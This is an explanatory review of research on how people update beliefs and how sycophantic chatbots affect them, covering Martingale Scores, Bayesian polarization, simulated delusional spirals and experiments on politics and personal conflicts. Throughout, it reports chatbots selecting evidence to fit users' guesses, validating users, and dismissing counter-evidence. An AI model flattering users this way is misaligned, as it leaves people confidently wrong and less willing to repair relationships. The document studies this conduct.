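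When the models reasoned step by step (chain of thought), 51 of the 54 combinations of model, instructions and question type had a positive score. The three exceptions all occurred when models judged papers under instructions to stick to their first view, which is odd, since that instruction should have raised the score. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for the forum's questions, many of which concern values. These figures are for a single step of reasoning, so the drift can add up over a long answer. Telling a model to think critically barely lowered the average score, from 0.075 with no instruction to 0.072. Debate, in which two copies of a model argued opposite sides, did better on forecasts, where 12 of the 18 scores were slightly negative and none of the 18 differed significantly from zero. On the other two kinds of question, almost all of the debate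 scores were still positive.

The Martingale Score matters more if it is related to accuracy, which He and colleagues tested using the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and what happened. Lower Brier scores are better, and a constant forecast of 50% earns 0.25. In chain-of-thought forecasting, setups with a Martingale Score near zero had Brier scores slightly below 0.25, while those with a Martingale Score around 0.04 had Brier scores above it. They describe the link as causal, but their evidence is a correlation between setups, and they did not find it for the judgments of papers.

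The study applied the score to text that six models wrote while reasoning, without new outside evidence. It did not test people, and newer models have since replaced all six. The results are a reason to ask whether AI advice has already drifted towards the model's initial judgment by the time people read it, but they don't show that reading the advice shifts people's beliefs in the same direction.

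Using the score on people also requires care. He et al. pooled hundreds of different questions, but an experimenter might give everyone the same evidence about one topic. Suppose three people see the unfavourable exam results and follow Bayes' rule exactly. One falls from 50% to 25%, Ruth from 80% to 57%, and Omar from 95% to 86%. Omar falls least because he started nearest the top of the scale, and the three together produce a Martingale Score of 0.32 even though they all updated correctly. The martingale property holds on average over all the evidence that might have turned up, and here everyone received the same bad news.

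Inaccurate starting beliefs also distort the score. Suppose people are overconfident, so that only 70% of the claims they rate at 90% are true, along with 30% of those they rate at 10%. If they learn the answers and accept them at once, their 90% ratings fall by 20 points on average and their 10% ratings rise by 20. The score is −0.5, even though only their starting beliefs were wrong.

### Changing one's mind without learning anything

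Someone who swings from 30% to 70% and back every week is not learning much, and neither is someone who becomes certain without being swayed by anything. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, test for both patterns by comparing how much a belief moves with how much its uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the belief. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the person's probability, so it is highest, at 0.25, when p is 50%, and zero when the person is sure. For anyone who follows Bayes' rule, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

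For example, a woman thinks a claim has a 50% chance of being true. She hears a signal that is right 70% of the time and then learns the truth. Her uncertainty falls from 0.25 to zero, so her expected movement should total 0.25. If she follows Bayes' rule, the signal moves her belief to 70% or 30%, a movement of 0.2 squared, or 0.04. The truth then moves her belief by 0.3 if the signal was right and by 0.7 if it was wrong. Weighted by their probabilities, the squares of these average 0.21, which brings the total to 0.25.

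If she instead moves only to 60% or 40%, the signal contributes 0.01 and learning the truth contributes 0.22. Her total is 0.23, which is 0.02 too low because she under-reacted to the signal. The table also includes two other responses to the same signal.

| Belief after the signal | Movement at the signal | Expected movement at the truth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (ignores it) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
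| 60% or 40% | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 70% or 30% (Bayes' rule) | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 90% or 10% | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.41 |

The test detects over-reaction much more easily than under-reaction. The largest possible shortfall in this example is only 0.02, and a person who completely ignores the signal passes the test. As Augenblick and Rabin point out, someone who missed the signal would have the same beliefs and could be rational. The test also can't detect any error in the first step away from 50%, because movement equals the fall in uncertainty for that step, whatever the person's new belief is. In this example, the under-reaction becomes visible only once the truth is known.

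A similar imbalance arises when only one person's beliefs are available. For a belief that starts at 50% and ends in certainty, a researcher can reject Bayesian updating with 95% confidence if total movement exceeds 5, but there is no comparable lower limit. For example, a voter may think that a politician will win unless he makes a serious gaffe. Each day without one should make her slightly more confident, so if the gaffe never comes, she will go from 50% to certainty in tiny steps, with almost no movement by this measure. One person's beliefs may move little because little happened, so a researcher needs data on many people or many beliefs to show that movement is too low.

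In a 2019 draft, Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters who gave continuing predictions about nearly 300 geopolitical events. Unlike Hill's participants, these forecasters changed their minds too much, moving about 20% more than their fall in uncertainty warranted. Those who moved a lot on one event tended to do so on others, so this looks like a lasting personal trait. Perhaps people over-react to weak evidence, such as an ordinary day's news, even though they under-react to strong evidence. If so, a measure of responsiveness to one kind of evidence wouldn't apply to another.

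### People who never move, and answers that wobble

A person who never changes a belief has a Martingale Score of exactly zero, the same as someone who follows Bayes' rule perfectly.

The next table compares four people on all three tests. Each starts with many beliefs, half held at 80% and half at 20%. These beliefs are calibrated, so 80% of the claims they rate at 80% are true. Each person then gets one piece of evidence about every claim, with a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1 for or against it.

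| How the person treats the evidence | Slope against Bayes' rule | Martingale Score | Expected movement | Expected fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives it full weight | 1 | 0 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Gives it half weight | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.007 | 0.015 |
| Gives half weight only to unwelcome evidence | 1 if welcome, 0.5 if not | 0.15 | 0.013 | 0.040 |
| Ignores it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dana, in the second row, has a slightly positive score even though she isn't biased towards her own side. At 80% she should rise by 12 points on good news and fall by 23 on bad news, but she rises by 7 and falls by 10. She falls short by more on bad news, so she drifts upwards on average. The third person, who discounts only unwelcome news, drifts more than three times as far. If Dana became still less responsive, her score would eventually drop back towards zero. A fall in the Martingale Score after people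 start using a chatbot could therefore mean that they had become more open-minded or that they had stopped responding to evidence. Only the slope against Bayes' rule distinguishes these cases, and measuring it requires evidence of known strength.

Noise in people's answers is a more ordinary problem. Someone who thinks a claim is about 65% likely may say 60 today and 70 tomorrow. Suppose people's true beliefs have a variance of 0.04 (a standard deviation of 20 points), their answers contain random error with a variance of 0.01 (a standard deviation of 10 points), and nobody changes their mind between two surveys. People who answered too high the first time will tend to answer lower the second time, and vice versa. The error in the first answer is added to the measured prior and subtracted from the measured change, so the covariance between them is −0.01. The measured prior has a variance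 of 0.05, so the Martingale Score is −0.01 divided by 0.05, or −0.2, even though no one's belief changed.

A distortion of that size would hide the drift of anyone in the table, and it doesn't necessarily cancel when researchers compare people who used a chatbot with people who didn't. Suppose researchers measure beliefs twice after the conversation, once before people see new evidence and once after. If the conversation led people to think harder about the question, and so halved the error variance in their first answer, the distortion in that group would shrink from −0.2 to −0.11. The chatbot would seem to have increased entrenchment when it had only made people answer more carefully.

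Noise and under-reaction have opposite effects on the movement test, so noise can hide under-reaction. Augenblick and Rabin show that random error adds twice its variance to the excess of movement over the fall in uncertainty. For the woman who moved only to 60% or 40%, an error variance of 0.01 in her answer after the signal would raise her total from 0.23 to 0.25, and she would appear to follow Bayes' rule exactly.

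One remedy is to ask for the prior twice. The researcher measures the change in belief from the second answer and regresses it on the first, so that the same error no longer appears on both sides of the regression. Another is to let people adjust their earlier answer instead of giving a fresh one, as Kovach and colleagues did. This removes much of the noise but also makes it easy to leave the answer unchanged, which may partly explain why so many of their reports never moved.

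### When growing apart is reasonable

Omar and his neighbour both followed Bayes' rule and still grew further apart, but the exam results moved their beliefs in the same direction. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, show that two people can also see the same evidence and each become surer of their own side without either making a mistake. What the evidence means can depend on their other beliefs, and if they disagree about those, they can properly draw opposite conclusions.

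Suppose teachers report that classrooms have become quieter since a phone ban. If pupils learn mainly through quiet work, classrooms have an 80% chance of becoming quieter when the ban is working and a 40% chance when it isn't. If pupils learn mainly by discussion, the figures are reversed, because a working ban would get them talking. Ruth and Karl accept all of this, but Ruth is 90% sure that pupils learn mainly through quiet work, while Karl is 90% sure that they learn mainly by discussion.

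Ruth gives the teachers' report a 76% chance of appearing if the ban works and a 44% chance if it doesn't, a likelihood ratio of about 1.7. Karl reverses those figures, so his ratio is about 0.6. Ruth goes from 80% to 87% confident that the ban works, and Karl goes from 20% to 13%. They started 60 points apart and end about 75 points apart, though both applied Bayes' rule correctly to the same report. A difference in how far they trust the teachers could have a similar effect. In simulations for an earlier paper, *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, the same team found that such cases were relatively common among the Bayesian models they considered.

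Neither Ruth nor Karl could have predicted this, though. Before the report, Ruth had to allow for the possibility that classrooms had become noisier, which would have lowered her confidence to 63%, and her expected belief was still 80%. Kevin Dorst's *Rational Polarization* (2023) argues that explanations like that of Jern and colleagues don't cover polarization that people can predict. People can often predict their own polarization, for example when they are about to spend time among people who share their politics. On standard Bayesian assumptions, predictable polarization must be irrational, whatever people's background beliefs and whichever sources they trust.

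*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a critical reply, illustrates the problem with a student who is undecided about two unrelated political claims. He gives each a 50% chance of being true, and so gives a 50% chance that they are either both true or both false. He knows that he will soon form political opinions, and that nearly everyone who does so accepts both claims or rejects both. If he ends up 90% sure of his party's line on each, he will think it 82% likely that the claims are both true or both false. He doesn't know which party he'll join, but he can already predict this increase, which violates the martingale property.

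Dorst accepts that people polarize in predictable ways but rejects the standard assumptions that would make this irrational. He argues that rational people can drift predictably when their evidence is ambiguous, meaning that they can't be sure how they should interpret it. If he is right, a positive Martingale Score in a group of chatbot users would not by itself show that they reasoned poorly. It would still matter whether the chatbot caused the drift, and researchers could test that by comparing the users with people who had no chatbot, without settling whether the drift was rational.

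## How agreement from a chatbot could raise certainty without new evidence

Someone who follows Bayes' rule perfectly can still become confidently wrong if she misunderstands how her evidence reached her. Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot about other schools that have banned phones, and it describes one where marks went up. The example is evidence about bans if the chatbot picked the school at random, but it is mostly evidence about how the chatbot chooses examples if it picked the school because Ruth had just said that bans work. Ruth may not be able to tell how the school was picked.

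*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) presents a formal argument for how this could happen. It describes an unbiased user, who doesn't look for confirmation or discount unwelcome news. Her only mistake is to treat examples that the chatbot has fitted to her guess as a fair sample of the world.

### Examples chosen to fit a guess

The user begins with some data, d₀, and gives each hypothesis h a probability based on it. She tells the assistant one hypothesis, h*, picking each with the probability she gives it. The assistant replies with an example, d₁, and she updates:

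p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀).

An unbiased assistant ignores h* and draws its example from the real world. Over many examples, the user comes to favour whichever hypothesis best predicts what actually happens. A sycophantic assistant draws its example from p(d | h*), the mix of examples that would turn up if her guess were right. Batista and Griffiths show that, averaged over the guesses she might state and the examples that might follow,

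average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀).

On average, her belief stays the same, because the examples arrive exactly as often as she expected. This is the martingale property again, but here it holds whatever the truth is.

Suppose marks rise at 75% of schools with a ban if bans work, and at 25% if they do nothing. Ruth is 80% confident that bans work, but they do nothing. As with the exam results, learning that marks rose at one school with a ban raises her confidence to 92%, and learning that they didn't lowers it to 57%.

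| How the assistant picks a school | Chance that marks rose there | Ruth's average belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 25% | 66% |
| To fit what Ruth says | 65% | 80% |

One random example moves her towards the truth on average, and one fitted example doesn't. But individuals can change a lot even when the average stays at 80%. If Ruth keeps saying that bans work and hears about eight schools, she should expect six where marks rose and two where they didn't. Her odds then go from 4 to 1 up to 324 to 1, or 99.7%. A neighbour who starts at 20% and keeps saying that bans do nothing will typically get the reverse mix and end at 0.3%.

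If a hundred people start out 80% sure that bans work, as Ruth did, their conversations can make them more certain without making them more accurate. Before every example, each person says either that bans work or that they don't, with probabilities that match their current belief. In a long enough conversation, nearly all of them become practically certain one way or the other. Their average belief stays at 80%, so about 80 end up sure that bans work and about 20 sure that they don't. The split would be the same whether or not bans actually work.

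Neither the Martingale Score nor the comparison of movement with uncertainty would detect a problem in these hundred people, because their beliefs change just as a well-informed person's would. But the score turns positive if people always state whichever view they think is more likely. Ruth would then go from 80% to 83.5% on average after a single example.

### Wason's rule game, with a chatbot supplying the numbers

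Batista and Griffiths tested the argument with a well-known puzzle. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2-4-6 obeyed a rule. They had to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set obeyed it. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Most students guessed a narrower rule, such as numbers that go up by two, and then proposed sets that fitted it, which Wason confirmed each time because they also obeyed the real rule.

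Only six students got the rule right on their first announcement. Before announcing it, they had tried nearly two sets that broke their current guess for every one that fitted it. The 22 students whose first announcement was wrong had tried about one set that broke their guess for every four that fitted it. Even after Wason told students that their rule was wrong, more than half of the next sets they proposed fitted it.

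*Failing to Falsify* (2026), which applies Wason's task to language models, cites later work arguing that testing examples that fit a guess need not be confirmation bias. The strategy is an efficient way to search for something rare, but it misleads when every example that fits the guess also fits the true rule, as when the guess is "up by two" and the rule is "increasing".

In Batista and Griffiths' version, the AI supplied the numbers and the rule was that all three must be even. They recruited 557 people online to play three rounds with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In each round, participants saw a set of numbers, starting with 2-4-6, typed their guess at the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. The researchers gave the AI different instructions for each group of participants.

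| How the AI chose the next numbers | Found the rule | Change in confidence, first to third round |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| However it liked (the unmodified chatbot) | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To break the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

In a fifth group the AI had instructions to praise participants' thinking but none about choosing numbers, and 11.8% found the rule.

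Random numbers helped because they nearly always rule out a narrow guess. Only eight of the 1,000 possible sets of three even numbers up to 20 go up by two. For the same reason, participants who saw 8-10-12 and wrongly believed that the AI had drawn it at random would have been right, given that belief, to become much surer of "up by two".

The gap in discovery between random numbers and the unmodified chatbot is too large to be chance, but the other differences are weaker. The group whose guesses the AI tried to fit did not differ reliably from the group whose guesses it tried to break, and the unmodified chatbot did significantly worse than the guess-breaking one only on a one-sided test (p = 0.043). Batista and Griffiths also concluded that the unmodified chatbot was equivalent to one instructed to confirm, but they counted any gap under 11.9 percentage points as equivalent, a margin twice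 the unmodified chatbot's discovery rate.

Most of the contrast in confidence comes from people whose confidence fell when their guess failed. Confidence rose by only 5 points with the unmodified chatbot. Some of that rise could come from stating a guess three times, and the study had no group without an AI to test this. Participants could also change their guess between rounds, so the first and third ratings may refer to different rules.

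Some participants left early, so the discovery rates cover the 504 who gave a final guess and the confidence figures cover the 512 who gave a final rating. Batista and Griffiths had planned to drop incomplete cases but recovered partial answers instead. In the random group, 16.1% gave no final rating, compared with 1.8% in the group whose guesses the AI confirmed. Even if everyone missing from the random group had failed to find the rule, its discovery rate would still be roughly 25%, so dropout can't explain the main result.

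Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that a guessing game about numbers is very different from politics or health. Chatbots in ordinary use also don't supply only supporting material. The standard chatbot that Conlon and Schwardmann tested gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but it still gave many against.

### A perfect reasoner with a flattering partner

Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated longer conversations to explain reports of what they call delusional spiraling, in which people become dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs after talking to a chatbot for a long time.

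In their example, vaccines are safe, but a user is unsure whether they are. In each round she voices a view, and the bot has two news headlines, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. Some of the time, the bot picks one headline at random and reports it accurately. The rest of the time, it gives whatever report would most support the view she just voiced, even if the report is false. π is the share of these sycophantic replies.

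The user knows how reliable headlines are, so she gives each one a likelihood ratio of 1.5 to 1, and she applies Bayes' rule correctly. But she assumes that the bot is always impartial. She starts out 50% confident in the falsehood, and Chandra and colleagues count it as a catastrophic spiral if she reaches 99% within 100 rounds, which takes twelve more reports for the falsehood than against it.

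They ran 10,000 conversations for each value of π. With an impartial bot, spirals almost never happened. Spirals were significantly more common when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, and they happened half the time when all replies were. At that point the replies carry no information about vaccines, and the view the user happens to voice first determines what she ends up believing. A bot that made up reports at random, ignoring her views, also caused spirals, but fewer at every level.

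Restricting the bot to true headlines made spirals rarer but didn't eliminate them, because a sycophantic bot can still choose which true headline to show. Even though vaccines are safe, at least one of the two headlines will be alarming in 64% of rounds. If the user keeps voicing doubts, a fully sycophantic bot will show her an alarming headline in all of those rounds, whereas an impartial bot would show her one in 40% of all rounds. She treats each alarming headline as evidence favouring danger by 1.5 to 1, and so drifts towards certainty that vaccines are dangerous.

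A user who knew the bot's rule would interpret the same headlines differently. The bot would have an alarming headline to show in 84% of rounds if vaccines were dangerous and in 64% if they were safe, so seeing one would count only 1.3 to 1 in favour of the vaccines being dangerous. A reassuring headline would mean that the bot had nothing alarming to show, and would count 2.25 to 1 in favour of safety. With these weights she would move towards the truth on average, so the bot's choice of headlines misleads her only if she misjudges how it chooses.

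The user in the main simulations applies Bayes' rule correctly but starts by giving sycophancy a probability of zero. Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero, so even a hundred agreeable replies in a row don't make her suspicious.

Chandra and colleagues also simulated an informed user, who starts by treating every rate of sycophancy (π) as equally likely and learns about the bot as they talk. She spirals far less often. When the bot is very sycophantic, she notices, discounts what it reports, and her confidence stays near 50%. When between 10% and 50% of its replies are sycophantic, spirals are still significantly more common than with an impartial bot. A sycophantic bot that reports only true facts is more dangerous to her than one that invents them, probably because selective reporting is harder to detect.

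A user who starts out 50% sure of a false claim, and whose assumptions about the bot are right, has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99% sure of it. This limit follows from Ville's inequality, a general result in probability, and holds on average across the levels of sycophancy the user considered possible. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a small increase in risk matters when a billion people use chatbots. That is fair, but the spiraling rates of up to one half apply only to users who never consider that the bot might be flattering them.

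It is also unclear what value of π describes real chatbots. Chandra and colleagues roughly estimate it at 50% to 70%, based on tests of leading models by Aaron Fanous and others in 2025. Batista and Griffiths report that the models in those tests behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases but abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in only 14.7%. π also may not stay constant. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) describes a later model, by Gallacher, in which the bot's sycophancy changes with the user's satisfaction, which makes spirals develop faster.

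### Do people notice what is missing?

Both arguments hold only if users misjudge how the chatbot selects its evidence. Enke (2020) tested whether people make this mistake when they know the selection rule, in *What You See Is All There Is*. Participants at the University of Bonn estimated the average of six numbers that a computer drew from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number on the side they guessed, adding numbers from the other side only if there were fewer than three. Enke explained this rule, and participants had to answer questions about it correctly before they could start.

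In one round, participants who had guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, so about 70 each, which made the best estimate 110. The median answer was 120 among participants who had to work out the missing numbers themselves, and 110 in a comparison group where the computer displayed a 70 in place of each missing number.

Across the main experiment and two variants, 60% of participants were best described as either correcting fully for the missing numbers or ignoring them completely. Feedback on earlier rounds didn't help. An on-screen reminder to think about the numbers they couldn't see cut the error by about half, which suggests many people had not thought of them. The informed user in Chandra and colleagues' simulation always considers what the bot might be leaving out, so real users who know about sycophancy probably do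 worse.

In some settings, people can take into account how examples were selected. In the experiment reported in *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions*, participants saw examples of things that shared a property and judged how widely the property applied. When the examples were all similar, participants drew narrower conclusions if they believed someone had chosen them deliberately than if the examples seemed to be random.

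Warning people about a chatbot seems to change what they think of it more than how it affects them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed real conflicts in their lives with an AI system. A label warning that the system might validate them even when they were wrong made people trust it less and consider it less objective. But the label didn't reliably reduce the system's influence on how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict. It didn't identify which considerations the system had left out, so people may not have known what to correct for.

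### Spirals in real conversations

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for a feedback loop in the chat logs of 19 people who had shown delusional thinking. Many came from a support group for people who felt chatbots had harmed them. An AI system checked 390,447 messages for endorsement of a delusion and flagged 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots'.

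The researchers then predicted each message from earlier ones. Their predictions were much better when they allowed the chatbot's messages to affect the user's later ones, as well as the reverse. Users influenced chatbots strongly but briefly, while chatbots had a weaker influence on users that lasted longer. Chatbots' earlier messages had the largest accumulated influence, on their own later messages. Chandra and colleagues' simulation leaves out this influence of the chatbot on itself, because their bot responds only to the view the user has just voiced.

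This is evidence of a loop but not proof that chatbots cause delusions. Something else, such as a worsening illness, could influence both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies, and an experiment that deliberately reinforced people's delusions would be unethical. Mehta and colleagues use "belief entrenchment" to mean that a user's delusional messages tend to predict more delusional messages from that user. This measures persistence, not how the user responds to contrary evidence.

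*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that chatbots attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages and sometimes dismissed counter-evidence. Such dismissals could entrench a belief in a way that selective examples alone wouldn't. Someone who learns from a chatbot to dismiss critics may give less weight to what critics report next.

### Telling inflated confidence from lost responsiveness

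In the theories of Batista and Griffiths and of Chandra and colleagues, the misled user still responds fully to evidence. If Ruth is at 99.7% after hearing about eight hand-picked schools, independent evidence against her belief should lower her log-odds as much as it would have before. Researchers can test this by giving such evidence, of known strength and from a source people know the chatbot didn't select, to people who have talked with the chatbot and to people who haven't, and comparing the fall in log-odds.

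As with Omar and Dana, the difference shows only after several results. After one result that favours the other side 3 to 1, Ruth's confidence should be 99.1% if she is still fully responsive, or 99.5% if the chatbot has halved her responsiveness, and few surveys could distinguish those figures. After six such results, her confidence should be 31% if she is still fully responsive, or 92% if she gives each result half weight.

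The rule game can't provide this test, because one set such as 2-8-14 completely refutes the guess "up by two". Anyone who understands the game must then abandon that guess, so there is no partial response to measure.

Researchers could also tell participants afterwards how the chatbot had picked its examples. If participants became more confident only because they misjudged how the examples were picked, their confidence should return to its earlier level. The firefighter experiments suggest that it would fall only part of the way, especially among people who had written out reasons for their belief.

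High confidence might itself make people less responsive, though, which neither theory allows for. Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, showed people a cloud of moving dots, asked whether it was drifting left or right, and then showed them more dots before they answered again. Adjusting the first display made people slightly more confident but no more accurate. Among the 28 participants, those whose confidence rose more tended to change their minds less often than before (a correlation of −0.69 between the two changes).

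Those people may have started further from the other answer, like Omar, or absorbed less of the contrary evidence, like Dana. The two explanations predict different patterns of response times. In a second experiment, with 23 people, Rollwage and colleagues found signs of both, but the loss of contrary evidence had the larger effect. Brain recordings from 25 other people also suggested that, after confident choices, people barely processed contrary motion.

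Boldt, Sun and Desender (2025), in *How disconfirmatory evidence shapes confidence in decision-making*, found the opposite imbalance in a different task. They reanalysed data from 176 people who judged the average colour of eight shapes. When rating their confidence, people gave too much weight to shapes that conflicted with their choice. These shapes were part of the display they had just judged, whereas Rollwage and colleagues' participants saw new evidence after making their choice. That is closer to the position of someone who has just finished talking to a chatbot.

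## Experiments on whether chatbots push people further toward their own view

Batista and Griffiths studied guesses about numbers, in which nobody had a stake. Other researchers have had people talk to chatbots about gun control, quarrels with friends and ways of dividing money, and measured whether people ended up further towards the side they started on. Their results conflict. Some studies found that agreeable chatbots make people more extreme, or more convinced that they are right. But in one of the broadest experiments, an ordinary chatbot moved people away from their initial view, even though most of its arguments supported it.

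### Political conversations

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated how much they agreed with gun control and how certain they were, had a short conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and then gave both ratings again. According to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), one group talked to the standard chatbot, a second to a chatbot instructed to validate their view, and a third to a chatbot instructed to question it. A fourth group talked to a chatbot about owning dogs and cats, which shows how much ratings change after an irrelevant conversation.

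*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the agreeable chatbot raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04. The disagreeable chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the conversation about pets, and also lowered certainty. Rathje and colleagues had expected the standard chatbot to make people more extreme, but it had no significant effect.

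Iyer infers that standard GPT-4o did not behave like a sycophantic chatbot. That doesn't follow, because the experiment measured changes in people's ratings, and a chatbot can favour the user's side without changing those ratings. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, GPT-4o was notably more sycophantic than GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people, used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini to test why agreeable chatbots make people more extreme. Rathje and colleagues split the agreeable and disagreeable chatbots into versions that supplied facts and versions that only validated or only disagreed. People were more extreme after talking to the agreeable chatbot than the disagreeable one when both supplied facts, but there was no difference when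 neither did. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

So the one-sided facts seem to have had more effect than the praise. This fits the theory that people become surer because they treat a selected sample as a fair one. Participants also saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, so they probably corrected little for the selection. Rathje and colleagues warn that people's preference for agreeable chatbots may "entrench beliefs". But their experiments measured extremity and certainty, which can both rise without any loss of responsiveness, as they did for Omar.

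Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, found no detectable effect from instructing a chatbot to agree with its users. UK participants rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 on a seven-point scale, spent about 18 minutes researching two of the four topics, then rated all the statements again. In the first trial, 1,147 people used either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe true statements more and false ones less, by similar amounts. Further trials, with 1,711 people, found no detectable difference between standard GPT-4o and versions instructed to support the user's existing beliefs or to argue for a randomly chosen side.

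However, these trials were poorly suited to detecting polarization because their main analysis compared average beliefs. If half of the participants believe a false claim about crime and half reject it, a chatbot that makes both halves surer can push them apart without changing the average. The researchers also measured what they called "extremism change", but they counted people who crossed the middle of the scale rather than people who moved further toward the end they were already on.

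The trials also don't prove that chatbots and search engines are equivalent. In the researchers' statistical model, doing research improved participants' ability to tell true statements from false ones by 0.26. The difference between chatbot and search was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Luettgau and colleagues had decided in advance that anything within 0.05 of zero was negligible. They treat the result as support for no difference, but the usual test of equivalence requires the whole interval to lie inside the negligible range, and this one extends beyond it on both sides. The chatbot could have been anywhere from about a third less effective than search to 50% more effective.

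### Does agreement move people more than disagreement?

In the first of Rathje and colleagues' experiments, chatbot agreement and disagreement had effects of similar size in opposite directions. Other studies found that one had a larger effect than the other, but which one varied between studies.

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment with 1,968 people on issues including housing, immigration and economic policy. Participants talked with GPT-4, which was instructed to strengthen their stated view, weaken it, or discuss something non-political. Attempts to weaken a view made people less confident in it, and the effect lasted for up to 21 days. Attempts to strengthen a view had no detectable effect.

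Sevi and Mekik's *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It* appears to describe the same experiment. The conversations lasted three rounds, and confidence fell by about 4 percentage points on average. These figures cover 1,293 people who answered questions both immediately afterwards and 10 to 21 days later. If this is the same experiment, about a third of the participants did not complete the follow-up, and the lasting effect might have been different for them.

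A ceiling effect like the one in Velez and Liu's experiments could explain part of the asymmetry. But the agreeable chatbot in Rathje and colleagues' work made people more certain, so chatbots can strengthen people's existing views, at least with other models and issues.

Atamer, Pinto and colleagues (2026) found the opposite asymmetry among 482 adults. Agreement from an AI system raised confidence, while disagreement did not significantly lower it. This pattern alone does not show that agreement has the larger effect. Suppose agreement raises confidence by 4 points and disagreement lowers it by 2, each with a margin of error of 3 points. Only the rise is statistically significant, but the two effects differ in size by just 2 points, with a margin of error of about 4, so chance could easily explain the difference.

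Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, studied single AI messages instead of conversations. Their 304 participants each judged 12 factual claims and 12 opinions on a slider from 0 to 100, read an AI response and could then move the slider again. They could not choose exactly 50, so everyone had to take a side. On facts, the AI was always right, and it agreed with 63.3% of people's first answers. On opinions, it agreed half the time.

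Wu and colleagues sorted all the judgments by what happened next:

| Change after reading the AI's message | Share of all judgments |
|---|---|
| AI agreed, and the person became surer | 28.7% |
| AI disagreed, and the person switched sides | 21.0% |
| AI disagreed, and the person became less sure but did not switch | 9.0% |
| No change | 22.1% |
| Moved away from the AI's position | 19.3% |

Reinforcement is the largest category, but the AI agreed with about 57% of first answers across both tasks. Roughly half of those answers became stronger. Of the 43% it disagreed with, nearly half switched sides and another fifth weakened. By this count, people moved towards the AI more often when it disagreed with them than when it agreed.

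The last row of the table shows that almost a fifth of judgments moved in the direction the AI had argued against, which suggests the data are noisy. Some participants had misunderstood which side the AI was on, but the share was still 12.2% when Wu and colleagues went by the side participants thought it had taken. The study had no group that adjusted the slider without reading anything, so it is hard to know how many of the other changes would have happened anyway.

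People with stronger initial beliefs moved fewer points in the study. As with Ruth and Omar, this can happen even when both people give the evidence full weight, so it doesn't necessarily mean that those with stronger beliefs were more stubborn.

### Advice about personal conflicts

The largest effects come from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of quarrels with three experiments and 2,405 participants. In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict taken from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault. The researchers chose cases in which readers had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants then read a reply that either affirmed or criticized their actions in the conflict.

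In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI system for eight rounds. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they asked for ambiguous conflicts so that people's judgments had room to change, and for fairly minor ones to avoid causing distress.

In all three experiments, participants rated how much they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. The table gives the estimated difference in these ratings, on a seven-point scale, between the affirming and the critical reply.

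| | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the warmth of the reply | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, varying whether the reply was said to come from a human or an AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

These differences are large for one short exchange. They also appeared in the messages participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. After a critical reply, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% after an affirming one. Neither a warm tone nor the belief that a human had written the reply changed its effect on people's judgments, although people trusted the adviser more when they thought it was human.

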